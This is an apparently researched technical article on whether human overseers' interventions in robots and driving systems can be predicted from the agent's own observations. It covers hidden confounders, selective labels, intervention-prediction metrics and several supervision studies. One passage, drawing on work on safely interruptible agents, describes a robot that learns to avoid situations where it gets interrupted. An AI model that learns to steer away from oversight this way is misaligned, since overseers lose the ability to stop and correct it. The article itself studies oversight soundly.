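# Testing whether human interventions are predictable from the agent's own observations

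## Interventions, observations and hidden causes

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions on the basis of the input it receives and adjusts its behaviour with experience. It may steer a car, move a robot arm or operate a web browser. Such agents make mistakes, so people often watch them at work. The person who watches, and who can stop, correct or replace the agent's actions, is the overseer. An intervention is any act by which the overseer blocks, corrects or replaces what the agent does, and a takeover is an intervention in which the overseer assumes control for a time. (Causal statisticians use "intervention" for something else, namely setting a variable from outside regardless of its usual causes. Here the word always means the overseer's act.)

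An intervention can prevent damage, and it also leaves a record that developers can train on. They can use a log of interventions to build a learned intervention model, which predicts or imitates what the overseer would do. They can also use human judgments more broadly to build a learned cost or reward model, which scores how bad or good a situation or action is. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking what robots do, distinguishes between schemes in which a person decides when to take over and schemes in which learned software decides. Developers can look up the inputs that the software uses, but a person can draw on anything she knows, including information that may never reach the agent.

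Human drivers react to horns and screeching tyres, which a car equipped only with cameras cannot record. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, raise the possibility that a car learning from such drivers will wrongly attribute their reactions to something in the camera images. An agent trained on interventions may similarly misjudge which situations are dangerous. An obvious check is to try to predict the interventions from the agent's own input, but success does not reliably show that the overseer had no private information, nor does failure reliably show that she had some.

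### The variables and the arrows between them

Let X be the observation, which is everything the agent receives as input at a given moment. The agent's history consists of its earlier observations and actions, which designers may or may not include in its input. I is the intervention, equal to 1 if the overseer steps in and 0 if she does not. Y is the outcome, such as 1 for a collision and 0 for none. U is a hidden variable that influences the overseer but is absent from the agent's observations and history.

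The causal relations can be drawn as arrows. Arrows run from X to I and from X to Y, because the overseer reacts to the visible scene and the scene affects what happens. Another runs from I to Y, since stopping a robot changes what becomes of it. U has an arrow to I by definition, but we need to find out whether it also has one to Y. A supervisor's toothache may slow her reaction without changing the robot's chances of hitting anything. A vehicle approaching out of the robot's view makes her press the button and also makes a collision likely. When a hidden variable affects both the intervention and the outcome, there is hidden confounding, and the recorded link between the two misleads the learner. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes a learner whose data contain only the observed context, the action and the outcome, even though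 whoever acted may have known U at the time.

Y(0) is the outcome that would have followed if the overseer had left the agent alone. We observe it only when she did leave the agent alone. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a lending company he advised. The company had repayment records for the loans its officers had approved but none for the applications they had refused, so it was hard to evaluate a program that would have approved some of the refused ones.

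### An invented example: the robot and the forklift

This example and its numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. A warehouse robot carries boxes across an aisle. Its camera always shows a clear aisle, so X is the same on every run. On 10% of runs, a forklift approaches from around a corner, out of the camera's view, but the supervisor can hear it. She stops the robot with probability 0.9 if a forklift is coming and 0.02 if not. If she doesn't stop the robot, it collides with probability 0.5 if a forklift is coming and 0.001 if not. A stopped robot never collides.

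In an example with 10,000 runs, a forklift comes on 1,000. The supervisor stops the robot on 900 of these, and 50 of the other 100 end in a collision. On the 9,000 runs without a forklift, she stops the robot 180 times for no good reason, and the remaining 8,820 produce about 9 collisions. The log therefore holds about 59 collisions in 8,920 unstopped runs, an apparent collision risk of 0.0066. If she had never stopped the robot, there would have been about 509 collisions in 10,000 runs, a risk of 0.0509, so the log understates the risk by a factor of nearly eight.

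The reason is that her stops removed most of the forklift runs from the sample. Forklifts come on 10% of all runs but on only about 1.1% of the unstopped ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on cases that people let through estimates the probability of the outcome given X *and the human decision*, rather than the desired probability given X alone. Here the two are P(Y(0) = 1 | X, I = 0) = 0.0066 and P(Y(0) = 1 | X) = 0.0509. Collecting a million more runs under the same supervisor would make the estimate of the first more precise but would not correct the gap between them. A manager who read the log might well decide that the aisle no longer needs a supervisor, even though her stops are the reason the log looks so good.

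Without further assumptions, the log shows only that the risk of never stopping could be anywhere from 0.0059 to 0.1139, because anywhere from none to all of the 1,080 stopped runs might have ended in a collision. D'Amour describes bounds of this kind, whose width depends on how many cases the human refused but the proposed system would accept. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also treats a decision maker who observes more than the recorded data as the harder case, and gives exact answers only under added assumptions, including that nothing unrecorded drives the selection.

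Counting each stop as part of the task creates a different bias. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted boxes fetched.

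Deleting the interrupted runs does not help either. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which an agent chooses between action b, worth γ/2, and action a, worth γ/3, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Action a can lead to a good state or a bad one. Suppose the overseer always interrupts in the bad state and the developers delete those episodes. The estimated value of a rises to 2γ/3, and the agent switches to the worse action. The agent in this example observes the state in which the interruptions happen, so a complete log would show how often that state arises, whereas footage of a clear aisle would not show how often forklifts come.

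Now replace the supervisor with one who pays no attention to the aisle and stops the robot at random on 10.8% of runs, which is exactly how often she stopped it. The interventions are as unpredictable from X as before: the picture never changes, and a stop follows it 10.8% of the time. But this supervisor removes forklift runs and empty runs in equal proportion. He leaves 892 forklift runs with 446 collisions and 8,028 others with about 8, and 454 collisions in 8,920 runs is 0.0509. The estimate is correct. (He is of course nearly useless as a supervisor. He lets through 454 collisions where she let through 59.)

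So failing to predict I from X does not by itself show that the data are misleading. Comparing the two supervisors would show it, because the risk in unstopped runs rises from 0.0066 to 0.0509 when the stops become random. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a statistical test for hidden confounders on this principle, using a randomised trial alongside observational data. Orseau and Armstrong's formal model is closer to the random supervisor. In their model, the agent's history sets the chance of an interruption, and an independent random draw at each step decides whether one happens. The supervisor who listens for forklifts fits that model only if the history includes her stop signal.

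The third version brings back the supervisor who listens and adds a lamp in the camera's view. In this building the lamp happens to be on exactly when a forklift is coming, perhaps because both follow the same delivery timetable. Within this building, the forklift is therefore effectively no longer hidden. X now varies and predicts the interventions well, since the lamp is lit for 900 of her 1,080 stops. The risk estimates are also correct, at 0.5 with the lamp on and 0.001 with it off.

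Then the company moves the robot to a second building that has no supervisor. Forklifts are just as common there, but the lamp is on in 10% of runs, whether or not there is a forklift. The robot has learned to halt when the lamp is on and go when it is off. That rule would have allowed about 9 collisions in 10,000 runs in the first building, but it allows about 458 in the second. The lamp is a spurious feature, an input that correlates with the true cause in the training data but is not the cause. The move is a distribution shift, a change between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets later.

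Learning methods can mistake inputs that merely share a hidden cause with an agent's actions for inputs that the actions affect. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) tested methods for identifying which inputs a simulated robot's actions affect. It added 12 inputs that the actions could not affect but that shared a hidden cause with them. On a walking task, a method that selects inputs by their statistical dependence on the actions kept 11.8 of the 12, and one based on inferring actions from the states before and after kept 8.4. The paper's own method, which sets actions deliberately and measures what changes, kept 0.2.

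### Why X and I alone cannot reveal hidden information

The contrast between the two supervisors holds in general. Let p(x) be the probability that the overseer intervenes when the observation X equals x. Suppose a second overseer draws a random number V, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X, and intervenes whenever V is less than p(X). When X equals x, this happens with probability p(x), so the second overseer produces the same joint distribution of X and the intervention I as the first, however the first made its decisions. Any record of observations and interventions is therefore compatible with an overseer who consults X and an unseen random number.

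Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Generative Learner for Distributional Causal Effects*, use the same device for medical treatments and other yes-or-no decisions, and note that it places no restriction on the probability of treatment. Causal conclusions depend on how the unseen number relates to the unexplained part of the outcomes. Chin, Jou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation*, give a version that extends beyond yes-or-no decisions, called the noise-outsourcing lemma. Under mild technical conditions, any random quantity can be written as a function of X and an independent uniform number. They add that neither the function nor the number is unique.

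That last remark is where hidden information gets in. For the random supervisor, V is a roll of the dice. For the supervisor who listens, one can construct a V that looks just the same from outside:

- If a forklift is coming and she stops the robot, pick V at random between 0 and 0.09.
- If no forklift is coming and she stops it anyway, pick V between 0.09 and 0.108.
- If a forklift is coming and she misses it, pick V between 0.108 and 0.118.
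- Otherwise pick V between 0.118 and 1.

The four events have probabilities 0.09, 0.018, 0.01 and 0.882. These are the lengths of the four intervals, so V is uniform. She stops the robot exactly when V is below 0.108, as the random supervisor does. The only difference is that a low V now indicates a forklift, and neither X nor I records this.

Adding the recorded outcomes does not reveal whether the supervisor is responding to something the agent cannot observe, either. A log with a 10.8% stop rate and a 0.0066 collision risk in unstopped runs could come from the supervisor who hears forklifts, or from a random supervisor in a safer aisle where the true risk is 0.0066. Yu (2026) proves the general result with a smaller construction in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. A demonstrator sees a fair coin that the learner cannot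 see, and plays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In one world the outcome copies the action, and in another it copies the coin. The records are identical in both worlds, but forcing the action to 1 produces outcome 1 every time in the first and half the time in the second.

Medical statisticians face the same limit. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) gives the example of estimating the effect of statins from ordinary patient records. If socioeconomic status is a confounder and the records omit it, the estimate will be wrong, and statisticians cannot detect the error from the data alone. An agent's log likewise needs to be supplemented with something from outside it, such as randomised stops, a new sensor or solid knowledge of how the overseer decides.

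### Where unpredictability comes from

Whether something is predictable depends on the inputs used to predict it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring the uncertainty of classifiers, separates uncertainty that shrinks with more samples from uncertainty that shrinks with more features measured per sample. The supervisor's stops involve the second kind, because adding audio from a microphone would make most of them predictable, while more footage of the aisle would not help. Interventions can also look unpredictable for more ordinary reasons, which need to be ruled out before concluding that an overseer has private information.

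People sometimes fail to intervene when they should, or intervene too late. In the experiment reported in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants found it hard to divide their attention between supervising a robot and sorting objects into classes. If a supervisor stops the robot two seconds late, the log pairs the stop with the wrong camera image, and a supervisor who misses the problem entirely appears to have approved of what the robot did.

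The predictor's input may be missing the robot's history. The same participants stepped in mainly when the robot stood still, slowed down or went back over ground it had already explored. A single image cannot show any of this, because a robot that has just paused looks like one that has been stuck for a minute. *Q-OIL* (2026) found the same tendency among eight people supervising a simulated robot, who intervened as its progress stalled. Such interventions appear random when the model receives only the current image. This is easy to address by adding the history to the model's input and repeating the test.

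People also differ in when they intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same four recordings of a robot exploring tunnels and let each of them intervene once per recording. Everyone saw identical robot behaviour before intervening, so differences in timing had to come from the participants. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to free itself. One intermediate participant described a personal rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds. The experienced group had only five members, and the statistics appear to treat each person's four timings as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Still, the training data for a model that pooled such a group's interventions would contain different labels for the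 same input, depending on who was supervising.

The remaining source is a hidden fact, something the human observes and the agent does not, such as the forklift or the horn. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a tail light, which a human driver watches but a drone filming from above does not record. The other sources can also mislead a learner. A supervisor may lapse most when the floor is busiest, which is also when collisions are most likely, and a company may send its experienced staff to its most dangerous sites. Whether a source can mislead the learner depends on whether the cause of the intervention also affects the outcome.

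Better records help tell these sources apart. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that logs mark which segments were autonomous, which were interventions and which came after the robot resumed. It also recommends recording what triggered each takeover, the action the robot proposed, the action executed and the outcome. The survey warns that a drop in interventions doesn't necessarily mean a better robot, because failures may have increased.

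### Measuring how well interventions can be predicted

Interventions are usually rare, so accuracy, the most familiar measure, is a poor one. Accuracy is the share of moments predicted correctly, and the base rate is the share of moments at which an intervention occurs. In the warehouse the base rate is 10.8%, so a model that has learned nothing and never predicts a stop is still right 89.2% of the time. With a base rate of 1%, it would be right 99% of the time.

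Precision and recall measure how well the interventions are predicted. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that were real, and recall is the share of real interventions that were predicted. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The table shows these measures for the supervisor who listens for forklifts, with the lamp in view. Her behavior is assumed to be the same in both buildings.

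| Prediction rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict a stop | 0.89 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Always predict a stop | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Predict a stop when the lamp is on, first building | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Predict a stop when the lamp is on, second building | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The lamp rule still has an accuracy of 0.81 in the second building, but its precision has dropped to the base rate, so its predictions are no better than chance. F1 can also mislead, because predicting a stop every time requires no information and still scores 0.19 here. That baseline depends on the base rate, and would be about 0.02 if interventions occurred at 1% of moments. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without its base rate, and scores from data with different base rates are hard to compare.

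Even a predictor with every relevant fact should be expected to score below 1. In the first building, the lamp conveys all the relevant information about forklifts, but F1 still reaches only 0.87 because the supervisor misses some forklifts and sometimes stops the robot for no reason. Unexplained variation is the part of the variation in interventions that the best prediction from the agent's inputs does not account for. What it consists of cannot be determined from its size alone.

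### Three questions for the tests

Tests for hidden causes of intervention come down to three questions, and they call for different data.

1. How well does X predict I? A log of observations and interventions is enough to answer this, provided the predictor also gets the history and, where several people share the work, the identity of the overseer.
2. Is the unexplained part related to what would have happened without the intervention? The ideal is conditional independence: given the observations, learning whether the overseer stepped in says nothing more about Y(0). The random supervisor meets this condition and the one who hears forklifts does not. Telling them apart takes outcomes together with some source of randomness, or assumptions that stand in for it.
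3. Does the prediction survive distribution shift? To find out, one needs data from a second building, or from any setting in which the lamp and the forklift no longer go together.

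## Robot arms: takeovers that follow stalled progress

An overseer who knows no more about a scene than the robot does may still take over at moments that look arbitrary in the log. *Q-OIL*, a study by Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, is a useful case because its participants watched a simulation and could learn about the scene only from their screens.

Eight people with experience operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. The screen showed a view of the whole workspace and a close-up of the gripper. To take over, participants used a desktop controller that moved the gripper and opened or closed it. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

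### Action quality and progress

To judge how well the robot was doing at each step, the researchers trained a separate reference policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each task. This gave them Q\*(s, a), which estimates how good it is to take action a in state s and then follow the reference policy, and V\*(s), which estimates how good the state itself is. The only reward comes at success, and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.99. V\* is therefore roughly 0.99^n when success is n steps away, which is about 0.90 at 10 steps and 0.49 at 70.

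Teegavarapu and colleagues found that progress, which they defined as the change in V\* over the last few steps, was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task. They also compared Q\* for the robot's action, divided by Q\* for the best one, and found the ratio nearly identical at takeovers and elsewhere. It should have been lower at takeovers if people took over because the robot had just chosen a bad action.

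Part of this contrast follows from how the ratio is calculated. An action that moves the arm directly away from its target wastes about two steps, which lowers the value by 2%, so the ratio stays close to 1 for almost any action that doesn't drop the object. People might well react to bad actions that barely change the ratio. But their own actions are also evidence against the idea that they had spotted a better move, since the share of corrections in which the human's action had a higher Q\* than the robot's ranged from only 51.8% to 69.9%.

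Participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their briefing described the task in those words, it may have produced some of the pattern.

### The progress rule

The researchers turned the finding into a rule that predicts takeovers:

1. Take the value of the current state and the value of the state k steps earlier.
2. Subtract the earlier value from the current one.
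3. If the result is below a threshold δ, predict a takeover with probability α.
4. Otherwise predict one with probability β.

They tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair with the highest F1. They used k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377 for all participants and tasks.

The threshold is negative, so a robot that stands still does not cross it. A robot 70 steps from success has a value of 0.49. To cross the threshold, its value would have to fall within nine steps to below 0.34, the value at 108 steps from success. Dropping the object might cause that large a fall, but hesitating over it would not. The fitted rule mostly detects setbacks, although the paper describes takeovers as following stagnation and its example runs show some after plateaus.

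The two probabilities are hard to reconcile with the held-out data (the part of the log set aside for testing), which imply that the overseer was in control for 8.4% of steps. An overseer who took over with a probability of at least 0.377 at every step would be in control far more often. The scores below therefore probably measure the threshold alone, counting every crossing as a predicted takeover.

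### Most predicted takeovers were false alarms

The table compares the progress rule with a rule based on the quality of the current action and with random guessing at the human takeover rate. *Q-OIL* reports the precision and recall in the first three rows for held-out data. The other values are calculated from a base rate of 8.4%.

| Prediction rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Takeovers predicted per 1,000 steps | Of these, real |
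|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 0.27 | 290 | 51 |
| Action quality | 0.114 | 0.449 | 0.18 | 331 | 38 |
| Random guessing | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.08 | 84 | 7 |
| Always predict a takeover | 0.084 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1,000 | 84 |

The progress rule is clearly the best of these, with about twice the precision of guessing. The action-quality rule barely beats a rule that predicts a takeover every time. Still, about 83% of the takeovers that the progress rule predicts do not happen, and it misses 33 of the 84 that do. Its F1 may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers describe the data they tuned it on as held-out too, so they may have tuned and scored it on the same data.

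Hidden facts about the scene are unlikely to explain so many false alarms, since participants had nothing outside the simulation to notice. In a follow-up with four people, the robot received the simulator's own state variables, so its overseers if anything knew less about the scene than it did. Lapses of attention, differences in patience, and the scoring could each account for some of the errors. For example, if the value falls for ten steps before someone reacts, the rule may predict a takeover at every step, and nine of those predictions count as false even though the person did take over.

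People can also have private plans. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do. They suggest that the tasks have several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. An overseer who plans to grasp from the left may step in when the robot goes right, so the hidden variable can be her plan rather than a fact about the scene.

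Anyone testing whether interventions are predictable should first add the history before inferring that the overseer knows something the agent doesn't. Here, using only the current action gives an F1 of 0.18, which might lead a tester to look for a missing sensor. Nine steps of history raise the score to 0.27 without any new sensor.

A low score can also mean that the predictor is weak, even when the agent's observations contain the information it needs. The progress rule relies on V\*, which came from a policy that had already learned the task, and an ordinary agent has no such function. V\* depends only on the state, so an agent that observes the full state has the necessary input in principle. But a predictor trained only on a log of takeovers would have to learn how far each state is from success, and it may have too little data to do so.

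Such a rule is also useful for choosing a training method. The researchers ranked six learning methods by how well they did under four human overseers, then ranked them again under simulated ones. Simulated overseers that followed the progress rule produced exactly the same ranking as the humans. This match is not evidence about what prompted any particular takeover.

### Reacting to actions, expectations and motion

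The action-quality rule comes from an earlier paper, *RLIF*, in which Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) modelled an overseer who compares the robot's action with her own. If hers is better by more than a set margin, she intervenes with a high probability, such as 0.95, and otherwise with a low one, such as 0.05. They acknowledged that real people may behave differently. They also tested their learning method with a human operator, and a real arm learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate in about 20 minutes. So a robot can learn from takeovers even if nobody can accurately model when they happen.

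The timing of a takeover affects what the robot learns from it. The method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to the others. If the overseer was reacting to nine bad steps, only the last one gets the penalty, and the robot has to learn from further experience that the trouble began earlier.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from what people expect the robot to do. Someone watching a robot move quickly towards a glass jar on the edge of a counter has to step in before it hits the jar, and so before she knows whether it would have swerved. She is less likely to bother if the jar is plastic. In their model, the probability that she takes over in state s, given that she would choose action a, is

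Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of her own action, and E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions a′ that she expects from the robot. The constant c is the effort of intervening. The cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.84 and −1 becomes 0.16. The full model averages over the actions she might choose.

In a study with ten people and a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole, this model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. It also did better than always predicting no takeover, but that is a weak baseline here because people intervened 30–40% of the time.

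The overseer's expectation is also a hidden variable, since the robot can't observe it directly. Korkmaz and Bıyık estimate it with a second network, which they first train on the same three runs that each participant watched beforehand. This suggests that a log should record what the overseer has already seen of the robot. Someone who has watched it drop three blocks that morning will probably step in sooner, for a reason that isn't in the history of the current attempt.

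They concede that their model considers only the current state and therefore misses people who wait to see whether the robot recovers. (In some of the simulated experiments, the "current state" included the three previous ones, so the model did get a little history.)

In a larger study, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 3,585 physical corrections that 120 people had made to a real arm as it put shapes into colour-matched holes. Their model predicted the timing of corrections from seven features of the arm's motion, and they conclude that people respond to the preceding motion as well as the current state. But their comparison shows only that the extra features help, because the baseline also received the whole sequence and differed in having one feature instead of seven. To show that history helps, they would have needed a version of the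 same model that received only one moment at a time.

Most of the features also depend on the position of the correct hole, which the participants knew but the robot did not. The researchers sometimes sent the robot to the wrong hole on purpose. So even a perfect score would not have shown that the robot could predict the corrections from its own input.

Wang and colleagues found that their predictions mostly improved when they removed the distance to the goal. This appears to conflict with the progress rule, but distance to the goal is a different measure from V\*. When the gripper loses its object, V\* should fall sharply, while the distance may not change at all.

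### Two reasons why history can help

If adding the history improves the predictions, the overseer may be responding to the history itself, as when she loses patience with a robot that keeps dropping things. A complete log then contains what she reacted to, so there is no need to look for a hidden cause. Alternatively, the history may be correlated with something that she knows and the agent does not. If deliveries to the warehouse come in bursts, a stop on the last run makes a forklift on the next one more likely. The agent still can't see the forklift, and the history helps predict it only while deliveries keep coming in bursts. The prediction score may rise by the same amount in both cases. An experiment could distinguish them by showing people clips that end on the same image but begin differently, and giving them no other information.

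Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, show why the history can mislead as well as inform. In their example, a program learns to price airline tickets by imitating experts. The experts know about seasonal demand and coming events, but the program's records omit these, so demand is an expert-observable hidden variable. Ticket prices also vary with operating costs, which are expert-unobservable because neither the program nor the experts know them when the experts set their profit margin. These costs affect the recorded price without influencing the experts' judgment. In robot supervision, a slow network connection might similarly delay both the arm's movements and the recorded takeover without the overseer knowing.

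In their model, the recorded action at time t is

a_t = π(s_t, u_t) + e_t,

where π is the expert's policy, s_t the recorded state, u_t what only the expert knows and e_t the disturbance that nobody sees. Past prices contain clues about the season, so the history h_t helps a learner estimate u_t. But past disturbances also affected the past states and prices. Predicting a_t from h_t therefore yields the expert's average action given the history plus E[e_t | h_t], the part of the disturbance that the history happens to predict. The learner mistakes this second part for the expert's intention.

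Their remedy assumes that disturbances more than k steps old are unrelated to the present one. The learner then looks for a policy whose errors average to zero given only the older history. In a simulated version of the ticket example, adding history without accounting for the disturbance barely helped: the learner earned little more than a random policy, as did one with no history. A method that accounted for the disturbance but didn't use history did better, and combining the two did best. This advantage nearly disappeared at k = 20, because history that old is a poor guide to current demand. Shao and colleagues also note that it is generally impossible to confirm the right k from the data. Their method would need adapting for takeovers, since it adds the disturbance to a continuous action such as a price, whereas a takeover either happens or doesn't.

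History can also mislead an agent once it acts on its own. Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found that learners trained on fixed records did worse on several control tasks when they could see the history, because they treated their own earlier mistakes as if an expert had made them. Learners that practised during training successfully used the history to identify what the expert knew. Takeover logs present a similar problem. Takeovers last for several steps, so a predictor that can see that a person was in control a moment ago will score well by predicting that she still is. The test should therefore score only the moments when takeovers begin.

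The remaining question is how much history to include. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) addresses the related problem of deciding how many past steps a model of a decision process needs. Its procedure adds steps one at a time and stops when a statistical test no longer detects any influence from further back. If no length up to a chosen maximum is enough, the procedure classifies the state as partly hidden. Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024) argue in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* that errors accumulate over such a series of tests, so the answer can be wrong even with a large sample. They propose an estimator that avoids this problem.

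For interventions, the maximum history length can also be set too low. In their tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues set the baseline time for stepping in at 10 seconds after the robot got stuck. If a supervisor waits that long and the predictor's history covers only the last five seconds, her decision will appear to depend on something hidden.

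## Cars: comparing the vehicle's data with data about the driver

If a predictor that has the history still misses many takeovers, the next step is to add measurements that the agent lacks and see whether the predictions improve. Cars suit this experiment because researchers can record data about the driver, such as gaze, posture and heart rate, as well as data from the vehicle.

### The added-inputs test

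Let X be the vehicle's own data, including its history, and let Z be the extra measurements. The test has four steps:

1. Set aside some trips for testing, preferably by drivers who do not appear in the training data.
2. Train a vehicle-only predictor of takeovers on X.
3. Train a combined predictor on X and Z.
4. Compare their errors on the trips set aside.

The most useful measure of error here is log loss. If a predictor gave probability q to what happened, its loss at that moment is −log₂ q bits, so the loss is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. The log loss is the average over all moments.

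An ideal predictor always gives the true probability for its inputs. Its log loss equals the uncertainty that remains about the takeover, written H(I | X) for the vehicle's data alone. The gap between two ideal predictors is therefore

H(I | X) − H(I | X, Z),

which is exactly the information that Z carries about the takeover beyond X. It is never negative, and it is zero only if Z and the takeover are conditionally independent given X.

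In the warehouse without the lamp, the picture never changes, so the best available prediction is a 10.8% chance of a stop on every run, which leaves 0.49 bits of uncertainty per run. If a microphone is added that reveals whether a forklift is coming, the chance of a stop becomes 90% on a tenth of the runs, which leaves 0.47 bits, and 2% on the others, which leaves 0.14 bits. The average over all runs is 0.17 bits, so the gap is 0.32 bits. The microphone removes about 65% of the uncertainty, and the supervisor's lapses and needless stops account for the rest.

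Accuracy can miss such a gap. If a measurement shows that the chance of a takeover has risen from 2% to 30%, "no takeover" is still the best guess.

A real predictor's loss is the remaining uncertainty plus an excess caused by limited data or an unsuitable model. The measured gap is the information Z adds, plus the excess of the vehicle-only predictor, minus the excess of the combined one. A gap can appear because Z presents something already in X in a more convenient form. It can also vanish or turn negative because the combined predictor handles its extra inputs badly.

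### Simulators with scripted hazards

*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) collected the right kind of data for this test from 17 people in a driving simulator. The data covered the car's motion and controls, the driver's eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance, her answers to questionnaires about stress and workload, and any side task such as reading or texting. The predictor used ten seconds of data from before each event and predicted with 96% accuracy whether the driver would take over.

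They compare seven kinds of classifier rather than groups of inputs, so their results do not show how much the data about the driver contributed. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 96%, although the six weaker classifiers used a reduced set of features. A separate statistical analysis linked the side task, the sequence of eye fixations and the car's speed to how quickly and how well people took over. It did not examine whether they took over or compare errors on held-out events.

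Most of the takeovers were also prompted by an alarm. Each participant met 45 events, and an alarm sounded in 36 of them, though half of those alarms were false. In the other nine, the simulated car failed to detect a hazard and gave no alarm. The vehicle data include the distance to the hazard, which a real car could not have recorded if it had missed the hazard. Pakdamanian and colleagues describe splitting the data randomly, but also checking that each participant stayed in one group, so the test drivers may not have appeared in the training data. All participants drove on the same simulated rural highway.

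Gupta, Mishra and colleagues study unprompted takeovers in *Modeling Driver Takeover Intention in Automated Vehicles with Attention-Based CNN Algorithm*. They trained a convolutional network on data from 47 people, who each rode through 12 scenarios in a simulated self-driving car, and reported an F1 of 0.989. The inputs were the car's motion, the time to collision, the traffic signals, the right of way, and the positions and speeds of the nearest vehicles and pedestrians in eight directions. The network also received each participant's answers to a questionnaire about aggressive driving. The simulator supplied the traffic data directly, whereas a real car would have to estimate them with its sensors.

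The network classified four-second windows by whether the driver took over during them. A window with a takeover can therefore contain the effects of the driver's own braking, so the network may partly be detecting takeovers already under way. Gupta and colleagues used fivefold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest, but they do not describe keeping the same participant's data out of both sets. If they split the windows at random, the training data contained near copies of the test data, because the windows overlap heavily.

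They say the score was high because most takeovers happened in hazard scenarios, which looked very different from the others. There were only four hazard scenarios: a lead car breaking down, a pedestrian running into the road, a car cutting in and a traffic jam. Even a plain decision tree scored 0.977.

High scores like these provide little evidence about hidden causes on real roads. In a scripted simulation, the researchers decide what can alarm the driver, and the software records it. The simulation leaves out causes such as a siren approaching from behind or the driver's memory that children often play near the next corner. A predictor can do well by recognising a handful of scenes. Simulators would be more useful for checking the test itself. Researchers could show participants a hazard, withhold it from the vehicle-only predictor, and see whether adding it back improves the predictions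 as expected.

### Recorded disengagements of test cars

Real test drives contain unscripted hazards. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) proposed training a predictor on recorded disengagements, the moments when an automated driving system hands back or loses control. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Kuhn's dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, used 2,549 disengagements from six months of BMW test drives near Munich. He matched them with an equal number of uneventful ten-second stretches, so guessing would be right half the time.

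Accuracy was 78.8% with the car's speed, steering angle, accelerations and rate of turning, 79.6% with its planned trajectories and 85.1% with camera images. Combining all three raised it to 89.1%. The comparison shows how much the cameras add to measurements of motion. Because the car had all of these data, the comparison does not test whether the safety driver knew something the car did not.

The car's own safety system also triggered some of the disengagements, for example because the car was too close to another vehicle, while the safety driver triggered others. The automatic disengagements follow from data inside the car, so the accuracy on both kinds together does not show how predictable the human ones were.

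Kuhn used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but did not describe separating the data by driver or road. If the same junctions appear in the training and test data, the camera may help partly by identifying places where the car has failed before. TUM acknowledges in its press release, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, that the system can predict only kinds of situation it has encountered before.

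The balanced test set also makes the system look better as a warning device than it would be on the road. The system predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate just under 15%. At those rates, if only one stretch of driving in 100 ended in a disengagement, roughly 19 of every 20 alarms would be false.

### Adding a camera that watches the driver

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the added-inputs test with data about the driver. Its data come from everyday trips in partly automated cars, recorded with one camera facing the road and one facing the driver. The benchmark contains 1,793 takeovers, and in 92.5% of them the driver was braking, accelerating or steering shortly before the assistance switched off. For 96% of the changes of control, software on the recording device also steered the car, so the device's driver camera was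 available to the agent.

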